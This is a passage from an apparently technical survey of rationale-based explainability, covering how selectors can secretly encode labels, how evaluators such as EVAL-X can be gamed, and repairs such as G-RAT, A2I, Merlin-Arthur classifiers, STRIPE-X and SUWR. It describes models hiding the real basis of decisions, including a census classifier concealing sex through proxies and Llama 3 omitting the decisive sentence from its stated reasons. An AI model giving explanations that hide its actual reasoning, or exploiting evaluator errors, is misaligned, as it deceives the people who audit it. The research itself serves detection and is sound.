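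The remedy, called VER, widens this range. During training it replaces each selected word with a probability of 0.3, putting in a random unselected word each time. The F1 rose from 66.5 to 72.0 for beer appearance and from 51.2 to 59.9 for palate, with gains of 1.2 to 3.5 points on three sets of hotel reviews. The researchers had also tried training the predictor on completely random selections, but it learned nothing useful, which they put down to the roughly 82% of words in appearance reviews that are irrelevant. (Another method, REAL-X, does rely on a predictor trained on random subsets.)

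VER does not change the number of selected words, so it leaves the crude selector's code intact. On average, two of the disguised selector's three words remain, and all three disappear in fewer than 3% of cases, so the predictor can still learn from the words that remain.

*Breaking Free from MMI*, another 2025 paper from Huazhong, drops maximum mutual information (MMI) as the criterion. This makes sense because a code satisfies MMI perfectly when the selector's own choices supply the data. In the invented clinic where the selector passes on a patient's height only in cases of pneumonia, the word "tall" fully determines the diagnosis. The new criterion replaces the cross-entropy with the norm (length) of the vector in the network's last layer, which removes the direct reward for reproducing the label. But the vector's length doesn't show whether the words that produced it are evidence, and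 a network that had learned a code might respond strongly to the code too.

REKD, a 2026 method that trains a small model to imitate a large model's selections, also makes training easier but doesn't reduce the incentive to use a code. If the large model used a code, the small one would learn to copy it.

### Guidance from a network that reads everything

Hu and Yu (2024), in *Learning Robust Rationales for Model Explainability*, explicitly address codes. They distinguish merely poor rationales from what they call rationalization failure, in which the mask encodes the answer, and cite Zheng and colleagues on this problem.

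Their method, G-RAT, adds a guidance network that reads the full text, gives each word a weight and makes its own prediction. The selector and predictor learn from it through an extra term in the loss,

5τ · (mismatch between mask and weights) + (1 − τ) · (mismatch between predictions),

where τ falls from 1 to 0 during training. At first the selector mainly imitates the weights, and later the predictor mainly imitates the predictions. Any word with at least an average weight counts as one to select, and words below the average count in proportion. G-RAT also adds random noise to the weights, so that a signal in the positions of the selected words becomes unreliable. Hu and Yu did not add the noise to the mask itself because they expected this to make training unstable.

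Their experiment comes closest to the crude selector among those that tested these repairs. They first trained a selector to mark the first word of a beer review if the review was positive and to leave that word out if the review was negative. They stopped when the selector got a chosen percentage of reviews right, then began joint training. The table gives the F1, with the model's accuracy in brackets.

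| Aspect and starting accuracy of the code | Ordinary joint training | FR | G-RAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smell, 55% | 61.6 (84.1%) | 69.3 (86.1%) | 74.7 (88.6%) |
| Smell, 75% | 1.9 (79.4%) | 1.8 (81.8%) | 58.5 (82.5%) |
| Smell, 80% | 2.4 (81.0%) | 0.2 (79.1%) | 5.8 (85.2%) |
| Palate, 55% | 0.2 (59.1%) | 26.5 (73.3%) | 62.1 (82.2%) |
| Palate, 70% | 0.2 (84.0%) | 0.4 (86.9%) | 50.4 (83.9%) |
| Palate, 80% | 0.2 (81.3%) | 0.2 (83.9%) | 0.2 (86.9%) |

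G-RAT recovered from codes that defeated the other two methods, but not from the strongest ones, so Hu and Yu's conclusion that it can prevent rationalization failure is true only up to a point. The test is harsh, though, since the guidance network also started from the sabotaged parameters. Accuracy is not a reliable sign of failure, since on palate G-RAT was more accurate with useless rationales (86.9%) than with good ones (82.2%).

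How well a repair works also depends on how the researchers plant the code. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, FR kept an F1 of 51.0 on palate, although the selector started at about 76%. Hu and Yu had kept the penalties on long and scattered rationales while preparing their selector, and they consider this setup closer to a failure that might arise in real training.

G-RAT offers little protection against the disguised selector. The guidance network is itself opaque and receives the whole text, so it can compute an answer and then give high weights to the words that support it. The selector would then learn to favor the same one-sided set of words.

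### An opponent that reads the leftover words

Another family of repairs adds a network that is trained against the other two. In the three-player game in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), for example, an extra predictor receives only the words the selector left out and is trained to predict the label from them. The selector is rewarded when this predictor fails, which encourages it to put all the informative words in the rationale. This is called complement control, because the leftover words are the complement of the rationale.

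This should rule out the crude selector, which leaves nearly the whole review behind, so the opponent can predict the opinion from what remains. If the leftover words keep their positions, the opponent can also count the missing words and decode the answer. The disguised selector should fail too, at least in long reviews, because removing three words usually leaves other praise behind. To defeat the opponent, it would have to pass on more of the evidence, including evidence against its answer.

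In practice the benefit has been small. Yu and colleagues compared the three-player game with ordinary joint training in 2021. The game's F1 was higher on smell (66.7 against 65.9) and film reviews (28.0 against 24.1), but lower on appearance (68.2 against 72.8) and palate (50.3 against 51.0). A rationale limited to a small part of a long review can't contain every opinion, so the opponent will often succeed whatever the selector does.

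### An opponent that selects words for the wrong answer

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) use a different opponent in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. They argue that joint training wrongly treats the selector's choices as a fair sample of the data, so the selector can create a spurious correlation in clean data. For instance, if the selector passes on full stops mainly from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive rating, which is encoding as Puli and colleagues define it.

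Their first experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems. They trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each beer review, with no reward for accuracy, and then trained a predictor on the selected fragments. This predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% right from the same fragments, so the fragments contained little ordinary evidence. But the predictor trained on fragments did much worse on new reviews, which suggests that it had largely memorised the training examples. The 58% may also understate the evidence in the fragments, because the predictor trained on full reviews had never trained on fragments.

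The repair, A2I, adds a second selector, called the attacker, which looks for words that will make the predictor give the wrong answer. The predictor then learns to give each label a 50% probability when it receives the attacker's words. If the predictor has learned to treat a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can easily find one in a negative review, whereas it often can't find real praise there.

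Some negative reviews contain praise, so the attacker will sometimes find real evidence. Liu and colleagues prove that the predictor will still give praise at least a 0.75 probability of being positive if praise is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones. For example, if the selector passes on a phrase from every positive review and the attacker finds it in every negative one, half of the predictor's targets for that phrase are 1 and half are 0.5, so they average 0.75.

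The same calculation applies to the full stop, though, so A2I reduces the benefit of the code without removing it. When the predictor's probability is 0.75, the loss is 0.42 bits per review. If the attacker finds a phrase of praise in only one negative review in five, the predictor's probability for it rises to 0.92 and the loss falls to 0.13 bits. The selector can therefore lower the loss by switching to words that are hard to find in the opposite class.

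This also hinders both constructed selectors, though only partly. The attacker can pass the crude model a single word from a negative review and make it answer "positive". It can also use the disguised selector's own trick by picking the three most positive words from a negative review, so that three mildly positive words are no longer enough for a confident answer.

The attacker succeeded very often against ordinarily trained predictors, but only about half the time against predictors trained with A2I. Liu and colleagues take the high success rate to mean that the ordinary predictors had learned meaningless patterns. But an attacker would also succeed with the invented film review by passing on "drags" and "loud", and "negative" would be the correct prediction from those words. The success rate therefore includes attacks that use real evidence from mixed reviews as well as attacks that use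 codes.

A2I's effect on overlap with annotations is uncertain. With about 10% of the words selected, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 on beer appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 on hotel service, but all the text experiments used a single random seed. Liu and colleagues used A2I as a comparison in their paper on VER, with about 15% of the words selected, and reported standard deviations. There, A2I improved on ordinary joint training by only 0.3 to 4.6 points across the six datasets.

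### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

An opponent of this kind can also support a mathematical guarantee. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) takes its setup from interactive proofs, in which a verifier checks evidence from a party it can't trust. The predictor, Arthur, receives features from one of two selectors. Merlin, the cooperative selector, sends features that should lead to the right class, while Morgana, the adversarial one, sends features meant to make Arthur name the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which selector sent the features and may answer "Don't know!".

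Their example uses pictures of boats and islands, all with sea and sky. Merlin could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island, and Arthur would soon learn this code. But Morgana can then send sky from a picture of a boat, and Arthur will answer "island". To avoid being fooled, Arthur has to stop relying on sea and sky, so Merlin has to send parts of the boat or the island instead.

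Two error rates, both measurable on test data, describe how well this works. The completeness error e is how often Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's features, and the soundness error s is how often Morgana gets him to give the wrong class. (For each, the worse of the two classes counts.) The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's features, which here means the chance that another input containing the same feature belongs to the same class. A patch of sea has a precision of 50% if it is equally common in both classes. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

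average precision ≥ 1 − e − r / (1 − e + r/B), with r = κ · s / a.

B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller one. a compares Morgana's success with Merlin's on inputs that contain a feature Merlin could have used. κ measures a kind of correlation in the data that weakens the guarantee. If the classes are the same size, the selectors are equally able, κ is 1 and both error rates are 5%, the precision is at least 90%, so a feature carries at least 0.53 bits of information about the class on average. If κ is 10 instead, the guaranteed precision falls to 61%, or about 0.03 bits.

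An example with 14 pictures shows what κ measures. One class has six pictures with a single fish each, all different, and one picture with six kinds of fruit. The other class has six pictures with one of those fruits each, and one picture with all six fish. Every fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 50%. But Merlin can send a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second, and Arthur will be right for 12 of the 14 pictures. Morgana can fool him only with the other two. Here κ is 6, and the bound correctly falls to 36%. The three-player game also fails on this example, because the 12 single-object pictures have nothing left over for the opponent to use.

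Nobody knows how to calculate κ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that it can't exceed the number of possible features in one input, but for rationales of three words from a text of twenty, that limit is 1,140, and a κ that large would make the bound on precision worthless. They assume that κ is small in practice and suspect that even a large κ would be hard for Merlin to exploit. The proof of the bound also requires exactly two classes and inputs that fully determine the class. In tests with pairs of handwritten digits, the measured precision was always above the bound calculated by assuming a small κ. The bound was close to the measured precision for large selections but dropped sharply for very small ones.

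In a test on census data, researchers gave Merlin an incentive to hide the basis of a classifier's decisions. They trained the classifier to accept only men, allowed Merlin to send one feature per person and penalised it for sending the person's sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin sent education for men and working hours for women, so the classifier still discriminated by sex although the features looked harmless. When the researchers required a soundness of at least 90%, Merlin went back to sending the person's sex despite the penalty. Under a heavier penalty it again stopped sending the person's sex, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance.

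The result depended on removing two variables, marital status and relationship, that are strongly correlated with sex. When they were included, Merlin could use them to signal the person's sex to Arthur. The guarantee is that a feature is informative about the class. A stand-in for sex meets this guarantee, so someone still has to recognise it as a stand-in.

The crude selector fails here, because Morgana can send one word from any negative review. The disguised selector works only to the extent that its words are real evidence. For Arthur to accept "acting", "superb" and "moved" as proof of a positive review, negative reviews must hardly ever contain words that would convince him equally well. This weakens Zheng and colleagues' argument that the reasons for the answer lie in the selector. Merlin may know the answer before he selects anything (the training procedure gives it to him), but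 if Arthur is sound, Merlin usually can't get a wrong answer accepted. His choice then mainly determines which valid evidence the user sees, though the user still can't see how Arthur weighs it.

This standard is hard to meet for mixed reviews. If a negative review praises the acting, Morgana can send that praise, and Arthur has to say "Don't know!" or require more words. Wäldchen and colleagues note that for many problems no strategy is perfectly complete and sound when the selection has to be short.

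### What overlap with annotations measures

Most of the evidence for these repairs is higher overlap with human annotations. Researchers have good reason to prefer overlap to accuracy, which stayed above 80% in many of the sabotaged models whose rationales were useless. But annotators mark the words that would justify the rating to a person, without looking at any model, so overlap measures plausibility. Liu and colleagues concede that overlap may not be a perfect measure, but use it because it is standard in the field.

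Suppose annotators mark "acting is superb" and "ending really moved me" in the invented film review, seven words in all. A rationale of "acting", "superb" and "moved" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 43%, which gives an F1 of 60. The score is the same whether the selector gathered evidence or decided on the label first, and whether the predictor used the words' meanings or only their positions.

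A very low score is still a useful warning, as in the sabotage tests on smell and palate, but a high score is much less informative. In Hu and Yu's test, the strongest code barely affected the scores for appearance, where ordinary joint training still reached 69.8. They explain that beer reviews usually open by describing appearance, so the code and the annotations both pointed to the start of the review.

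Another weakness of the beer annotations is that almost all the annotated reviews are positive. Liu and colleagues report only 13 negative reviews out of 936 for appearance, 29 out of 877 for smell, and 20 out of 805 for palate. A selector could therefore use the default-class signal that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, passing on real praise from positive reviews and filler from negative ones, and lose at most about three points of F1 on these data. The hotel annotations are split almost evenly between positive and negative reviews, so they would expose this behavior.

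Conversely, a model that does rely on exclamation marks gets a low score for showing them. Comparing training methods by overlap may therefore favour selectors that show what people expect, which could lead a selector to show "disappointed" and hide "Iran".

Testing the predictor requires changing what it receives. Liu and colleagues gave trained predictors the annotators' words in place of the selector's. VER made the predictors more accurate on those words, so the predictors had evidently learned more of the words' ordinary meaning. But a predictor that can use ordinary evidence may still rely on a code when its own selector supplies one.

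## Judging selections with a predictor trained on random subsets

A predictor can't have learned a selector's code if the two never trained together. Holvoet relied on this to measure the gap between two predictors, but the one trained without the selector had trained on full texts, so it may have misjudged fragments. *Have We Learned to Explain?* avoids this problem with EVAL-X, a predictor trained on randomly chosen fragments.

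Testing a network on fragments it never trained on can give badly misleading results. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, wrapped a film-review classifier in a program that detected whether its input was a full review, the highlighted words or the leftover words. The program lowered the classifier's confidence on leftover words. One standard score measures how far confidence falls when the test removes the highlighted words. For attention highlights, the program raised this score from 0.18 to 0.89 without changing the answers or highlights for full reviews.

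### What EVAL-X learns

EVAL-X trains on the original data with a fresh random mask r for each example. Each digit of r is 1 with probability one half, whatever the input. Training maximises

average over examples and masks of log q(y | r ⊙ x),

where q is the probability that the predictor gives to the right label y. A special marker replaces each hidden feature, so the predictor can tell a hidden pixel from a black one.

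With d features there are 2ᵈ equally likely masks, and the objective is the average of 2ᵈ scores, one per mask. The masks are drawn without looking at the input, so they carry no information about the label. The predictor can only use the visible values, and its best prediction is the true probability of the label given those values. Suppose that 70% of the inputs with certain visible values have the label 1. If the predictor gives label 1 a probability of q, its average score on these inputs is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7.

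In the invented clinic, the selector gives its predictor a patient's height only when the patient has pneumonia, so that predictor assigns a tall patient a 100% probability of pneumonia. EVAL-X is trained on the heights of patients with colds as often as those of patients with pneumonia, so it assigns the same patient a 50% probability.

EVAL-X was also the separate predictor that did little better than guessing when given only the single pixels L2X selected. A random mask keeps about 392 of the 784 pixels, so EVAL-X had practically never trained on one pixel alone, and its accuracy may be a poor estimate of how well one pixel predicts the label. The conclusion about L2X still holds, because one pixel carries far too little information to explain L2X's accuracy.

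EVAL-X can be checked directly when there are few features. The researchers trained 2,048 separate networks on their artificial data, one for every subset of the eleven variables. EVAL-X's AUC was 0.001 to 0.027 lower than the separate networks' AUC, and the ranking of the selection methods was almost the same. The same check for a twenty-word review would take more than a million networks.

### Why retraining can hide a code

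In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed another way to deal with unfamiliar inputs. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new network on the altered data and measures how far accuracy falls. A companion test keeps only those features and retrains on them.

A new network trained on the selected features can learn a code in which the choice of feature reveals the label. In the clinic example, it would see a height for every training patient with pneumonia and a hair colour for every one with a cold, so it would learn to diagnose everyone correctly. *Have We Learned to Explain?* makes this objection to ROAR, which it describes as training on the selected features.

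Tests that remove the selected features can also miss encoding. Puli and colleagues prove this with their example of three coin flips, in which the selector shows whichever of a and b is relevant but hides c, the flip that decides between them. After ROAR removes the relevant flip, the other two contain no information about the label, and a retrained network can only guess. The selector therefore gets the best possible ROAR score despite hiding c.

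### Training a selector against an independent predictor

REAL-X, from the same paper as EVAL-X, uses this kind of predictor in training. The predictor learns only from random masks. The selector learns to maximise

average of [log q(y | m ⊙ x) − λ · (number of selected features)],

where m is its own mask. The selector adapts to the predictor, but the predictor never adapts to the selector. It makes little difference whether the two train at the same time or the predictor trains first.

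The researchers compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and BASE-X, a jointly trained method they built for comparison. On the artificial datasets, REAL-X always selected the branching variable, while the other methods often left it out. It also found 94% to 98% of the relevant variables, compared with 76% to 86% for the other methods. However, 3% to 11% of its selections were irrelevant, compared with 1% to 3% for INVASE. The researchers attribute this higher rate to REAL-X having to predict from random selections. Its accuracy was at most 1.2 percentage points below INVASE's.

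On handwritten digits, the methods looked alike until EVAL-X replaced their own predictors:

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

REAL-X still lost seven points, although its own predictor and EVAL-X had both been trained on random masks. With perfect training, the two would give identical answers. The selector had probably learned to exploit errors in its own predictor that EVAL-X didn't share.

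The chest X-ray test used 5,600 images, about half of them showing an enlarged heart. Doctors diagnose this by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest, so a useful selection should show the edges of both. A network that saw whole images classified 78.0% correctly. Accuracy on L2X's selections was 75.0% with its own predictor but 54.0% with EVAL-X. For BASE-X, it fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. EVAL-X therefore did little better than chance on either method's selections.

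Two radiologists then judged the selections for 50 randomly chosen test images. For each image, they saw the four methods' selections in random order and ranked them by whether each gave enough information for a diagnosis, with ties allowed. The average rank was 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The radiologists clearly preferred REAL-X, but the ranks don't establish that they could have made the diagnosis from its selections alone. The ranks also measure plausibility, so the evidence against encoding has to come from EVAL-X.

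### Encoding that EVAL-X scores well

Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for a score. A weak detector gives its highest score only to selectors that don't encode. A strong detector scores every selector that doesn't encode above every one that does. They prove that EVAL-X is a weak detector. When a selector gets the best possible EVAL-X score, the selected values predict the label as well as the whole input does, so the choice of features can't add any information about the label.

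EVAL-X is not a strong detector, which matters as soon as a designer limits the length of the rationale. In the example with three coins, EVAL-X gives these results (the score is the average natural logarithm of the probability for the right label, so higher is better):

| Selector | Encodes | Accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows c and the relevant coin | no | 90% | −0.33 |
| Shows the relevant coin, hides c | yes | 90% | −0.44 |
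| Always shows a | no | 70% | −0.61 |
| Always shows c | no | 50% | −0.69 |

If the limit is one coin, the encoding selector wins. EVAL-X is as accurate with that coin as with the complete rationale, because it always predicts the value of the coin it is given. Only its confidence is too low, at 70% instead of 90%, so comparing accuracies would not reveal the hidden coin.

REAL-X therefore encodes under such limits too. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, in which a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, dog or cat. When REAL-X could select only one patch, it always selected the relevant animal and left out the colour. In simulated data with a limit of one variable, it made the equivalent selection for at least 80% of inputs. Its predictor had not learned a code, but the selector still based its choice on information that it left out.

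Their remedy subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α · ENCODE-METER.

ENCODE-METER measures how much a selector encodes. To estimate this, another network predicts whether the selector would choose this set, once from the selected values alone and once from the values and the label. If the label improves the prediction, the choice carries information about the label.

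For any selector that encodes and any that doesn't, a large enough α guarantees that the one that doesn't encode scores higher. Its score can't be below −H(y), which is −0.69 for a balanced yes-or-no label, because predicting the true probabilities given some values is on average at least as good as always predicting 50%. A selector that encodes scores below −H(y) once α is large enough. In the coin example, the 0.15 bits of encoding equal about 0.10 in the units of the score, so any α above about 2.5 is enough.

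Puli and colleagues set the penalty weight α to 20. On the animal images, the selector that hid the colour had scored −0.41 without the penalty, ahead of the −0.61 scored by a selector that always showed the same animal patch. With the penalty, its score dropped to −0.87 and it fell behind. But the α required depends on the selector, and a code that carries a tenth as much information needs an α about ten times as large. A large α also magnifies any error in estimating ENCODE-METER.

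The strong standard ranks a selector that always shows the useless coin c above one that shows the relevant coin. For film reviews, it would rank a selector that always shows the first word above one that picks "superb" with slight encoding. STRIPE-X is therefore better suited to detecting encoding than to choosing the most helpful rationale.

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to Llama 3, a language model released in 2024. Each invented review described a day and a film with one adjective each, followed by a second sentence that was either an instruction to swap the adjectives or just an ending to the review. They prompted the model to give the film's sentiment and all the words behind its choice. In more than 70% of cases, Llama 3 gave the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, far below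 the −0.69 line.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) found that the position of a mark can also distort tests of written explanations. A language model is given a description of what a feature inside another model responds to, and judges whether it fits the marked words in short passages. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked, without using the description, did better than the language models. On passages without this cue, one scorer's predictions correlated with the feature's real activity at 0.331 with the right description and 0.013 with shuffled descriptions. Comparing a score with that of a rule that doesn't use the explanation serves much the same purpose as EVAL-X.

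### Choosing words to suit the label

Zheng and colleagues' disguised selector is harder to detect with EVAL-X, because the words it selects are real evidence for the answer. Hsia and colleagues tested a version of it on film reviews. An ordinary classifier with 92.5% accuracy first labelled the full text of each review. The selector then passed on the words in the review most typical of that label in the training data.

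EVAL-X got 61.5% right from one such word, 83.7% from ten and 92.4% from a hundred. *Have We Learned to Explain?* treats a sharp drop in accuracy as the sign of encoding. Hsia and colleagues set the threshold for that drop at 10%. Selections of ten words only just pass, while longer ones pass easily.

They conclude that anyone can inflate EVAL-X's scores. A defender could argue that EVAL-X worked as intended, since it tests whether the selected words predict the label, and these words do. But EVAL-X cannot detect whether the selector had already decided the label before choosing the words. ENCODE-METER should in principle detect this, because the choice of words depends on the rest of the review.

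In their second attack, which is harder to excuse, the selector searched for any word that made several copies of EVAL-X, trained with different random seeds, give the desired answer. A single word chosen this way led a new copy to the right answer in 84% of reviews. Some of these words may have been good evidence, but the method would equally accept a meaningless word if the copies shared an error.

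### Revealing features one at a time

SUWR (sequential unmasking without reversion), a method from Oosterhuis and colleagues, needs no independent predictor to rule out leakage. At each step, its selector either reveals more features or stops, and the predictor then answers from the revealed features.

The selector never receives a feature that stays hidden, so the guarantee holds however well or badly the networks train, whereas EVAL-X's requires a perfectly trained predictor.

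However, predictions from a short rationale may be less accurate. In the coin example, SUWR can reveal c and then the relevant coin, which gives 90% accuracy with two features. With a limit of one, it has to select before any feature is revealed, and its accuracy is at most 70%.

To measure this cost more generally, Oosterhuis and colleagues calculated the best accuracy possible without leakage for a problem with ten binary features. Each feature can be hidden, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, and an optimisation program assigned a selection probability to each. The label was

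y = (x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + x₅x₆ + x₇x₈ + x₉x₁₀)².

L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet all did better than this limit, so all four leaked. TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, even though two features can't determine a sum of five products. SUWR came close to the limit but stayed within it.

Avoiding leakage did not lower accuracy on new data. On three artificial datasets with a branching variable, SUWR's AUC was 0.810, 0.816 and 0.896, against 0.748, 0.774 and 0.842 for REAL-X. Oosterhuis and colleagues suspect that leakage makes overfitting easier. The comparison may somewhat understate REAL-X's performance, since its own paper reported an AUC of 0.782 on the first dataset.

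On small pictures of clothing, SUWR revealed patches of nine pixels each. It was more accurate with six patches than a method that showed the same ten patches of every picture. It recognised one pair of trousers from two patches. On handwritten digits, its advantage over a fixed selection nearly disappeared when more than thirty pixels were revealed.

SUWR also has to rerun its selector at every step, which becomes slow for long inputs. The blind first choice is a particular problem for text. The centre of a clothing picture is a sensible place to look first, but the fourteenth word of one review is unrelated to the fourteenth word of the next, so the first few choices would mostly be wasted.

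### Short fragments and what they leave out

EVAL-X and REAL-X also have a problem with text. Hsia and colleagues point out that subsets of words don't generally resemble natural documents. Training the predictor on such subsets makes them familiar to it, but the predictor is then no longer the model the user wanted to understand.

Keeping each word with probability one half also produces too few subsets as short as the rationales being judged. In a twenty-word review, only about 0.13% of random masks keep three words or fewer. In a 145-word beer review, nearly all masks keep between 55 and 90 words. The optimal predictor would handle every subset, but a real network sees almost no short ones during training. Varying the share of hidden words during training, as Madsen and colleagues do, would help.

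A selector can exploit the evaluator's errors on rare subsets. Puli and colleagues construct a case in which the evaluator wrongly predicts "yes" with certainty from one noise variable and "no" with certainty from another. A selector that can determine the answer from the full input can get a perfect score by passing on the matching noise variable. It can encode the answer this way without being trained jointly with the evaluator, since it only has to find the evaluator's mistakes.

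Besides detecting codes, a predictor trained on random subsets lets a user compare its prediction from "superb" alone with its prediction from "superb" and "acting" together. Such comparisons show how much each word contributes but not the computation behind the prediction, even if the selection is free of encoding. Puli and colleagues describe a model that correctly names the winner of a ski halfpipe event held three years after her debut in 2021. A reader could not tell from a rationale containing the event, "2021" and "3 years after" whether the model had computed the year 2024.

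## What people can infer about the model from its rationales

Someone who has read many of a model's explanations should have some idea of how it will treat the next case. Researchers call this simulatability and measure it by how accurately an observer, either a person or another model, predicts the model's answers with the help of its explanations. Zheng and colleagues consider this kind of understanding the practical purpose of an explanation, which is one reason they insist that people must understand the selector.

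### Replacing one word with a near-synonym

To find out how predictable selectors are, Zheng and colleagues trained two rationale models on single sentences from film reviews, labelled with five classes from strongly negative to strongly positive. One model followed Lei and colleagues and learned through REINFORCE to give each word a weight of either zero or one. The other used the continuous weights of Bastings and colleagues, and any word with a weight above zero counted as selected.

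The researchers then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time. They used BERT to generate 30 candidate words and kept only those that the dictionary database WordNet lists as synonyms of the original. For example, "Escapism in its purest form" became "Escapism in its purest kind". Five graduate students checked 100 altered sentences and judged that 91 had kept their sentiment. They also thought that the original rationale still supported the prediction in all 91.

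The analysis covered only replacements that left the model's prediction unchanged.

| | Continuous weights | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on five classes | 47.3% | 43.3% |
| Share of words selected | 24.9% | 23.1% |
| Replacements that changed the rationale | 33.5% | 22.6% |
| Replacements that changed it by exactly one word | 25.5% | 21.4% |
| Share of changes at the replaced word | 29.6% | 78.3% |

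About 70% of the continuous model's changes therefore affected words other than the replaced one, often five or more words away. Per 100 replacements, there were about 30 such changes for the continuous model and about 5 for the REINFORCE model. At the replaced word itself, the continuous model had fewer changes, about 13 compared with about 19. Its selections evidently depended more on the surrounding words. The counting rule also makes the continuous model look less stable than it was, because a weight that moves from 0 to 0.05 counts as much as one that moves from 0 to 1.

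The changes were spread across the sentences, and very few sentences were unstable under most replacements, so a user could not simply learn to distrust a certain type of sentence.

### A hidden signal or equally good words

Zheng and colleagues suggest that these unstable selections could carry subtle cues to the predictor. Their test can't establish this, because selections that serve purely as a code can be perfectly stable. For example, the choices of their own crude selector depend only on the predicted label, so swapping in a near-synonym would never change them if the prediction stayed the same.

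Redundancy is a more ordinary explanation for the instability. In the invented film review, "superb" and "moved" might each be enough to predict "positive". If leaving out either one barely affects the loss, a tiny difference in the selector's scores decides which word it passes on, and replacing "ending" with "finale" could change that choice. The students' judgment that the old rationale was still adequate is compatible with this, because other rationales could be adequate too.

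The types of words that changed add little support for redundancy. Adverbs made up 13% of the words that the REINFORCE model selected but only 2% of its changes, which fits Zheng and colleagues' expectation that adverbs and adjectives would be stable because they express most of the sentiment. But adverbs had little opportunity to change, because the procedure never replaced one and most of this model's changes happened at the replaced word.

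A better test would be to give the old and new rationales to a predictor that wasn't trained with the selector, such as EVAL-X. If it made the same prediction from both, the words would probably be interchangeable.

Even harmless redundancy limits what a user can infer, because the model may still treat a word that the rationale omits as good evidence. The selectors passed only about a quarter of the words to the predictor, so many of the replaced words were probably outside the rationale. Whenever replacing one of those words changed which other words were selected, an unselected word had influenced the predictor's input, which violates the no-leakage condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues.

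### Recognising a selector's real choices

In the user study by Zheng and colleagues, graduate students with machine-learning knowledge tried to recognise how replacing a word had affected a selector's rationale. They first saw ten examples, each showing the original and altered sentences with the model's real rationales. They then answered 20 questions. Each showed the same sentence pair twice, once with the real rationales and once with a mismatched set, and the student had to pick the real set.

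The four students gave 20 answers each and got 45 of the 80 right, or 56%. If they had guessed every time, they would have had about a 16% chance of getting 45 or more right. Treating the answers as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 67% for the true success rate, but the real uncertainty is larger because each student gave 20 of the answers.

The result therefore makes it unlikely that ten examples are enough to predict this selector well, but it can't rule out a modest ability. With a true success rate of 60%, the students would have had only about an even chance of reaching the 48 correct answers needed to exclude guessing at the usual 5% level. Their comments fit with guessing. Some said they had looked at grammar or unusual words, and one described their approach as "lots of guessing".

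The task was also very hard, because changed rationales usually differed by a single word. A person could fail it and still predict the model's answers, since interchangeable words lead to the same answer.

### How much text a reader needs

Rationale models usually keep their selections short, partly because designers assume that people find short explanations easier to understand. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption with LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model whose rationales can be set to any length. Using half of each film review, LimitedInk reached an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.91 for a model that used the full text.

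The study used 100 film reviews and 110 crowd workers, who saw only the rationale and guessed the sentiment of the full review. The rationales contained 10% to 50% of the text. For comparison, other workers saw randomly chosen pieces of the same total length. Nobody saw the same review twice, so the workers couldn't combine several rationales from one review. The table gives the workers' F1 scores on negative reviews.

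| Share of text shown | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Random pieces | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When workers saw 10% of the text, they labeled 61% of all reviews correctly from rationales and 63% from random pieces. Shen and colleagues report a statistically significant difference, but their test compares how often workers chose each label rather than how often they were right, so the two-point deficit could be due to chance. The shortest rationales gave no measurable advantage over random text, but those with 30% or more of the text gave a clear one. Shen and colleagues estimate that the benefit levels off at about 40%, whereas earlier studies of the same reviews mostly used 10% to 30%.

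Length is probably not the only factor. Readers in the study by Jain and colleagues did well with one unbroken passage, which may be easier to understand than scattered pieces.

These results are weak evidence of whether people understood the model. Shen and colleagues used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so someone who could read reviews well but knew nothing about the model would have scored just as highly. Similarly, the radiologists who ranked selections from chest X-rays judged whether each selection was enough for a diagnosis, not what the model would answer. To measure understanding of a model, a study has to include cases where the model is wrong or uses patterns that people would not expect.

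### Learning a model from its weights

Fake hotel reviews meet that requirement because people can barely recognise them. On the dataset used in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), people are right about 60% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a linear model based on single words and 89.8% for BERT. Participants therefore couldn't rely on their own judgement and had to learn the model's patterns.

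In the study, 173 crowd workers each spent about 90 minutes on 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews. For every review, they first guessed whether the model would classify it as genuine or fake. They then edited the text to lower the model's confidence in its answer, and saw the effect of each edit immediately. During training, most groups saw highlights showing how much each word counted. The test reviews had no highlights, so that an explanation couldn't reveal the model's answer.

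The highlights showed the linear model's actual weights. For BERT, the highlights came from LIME, integrated gradients (a gradient-based method), or a linear model trained to imitate BERT. One group also saw the imitating model's 20 strongest words for each class.

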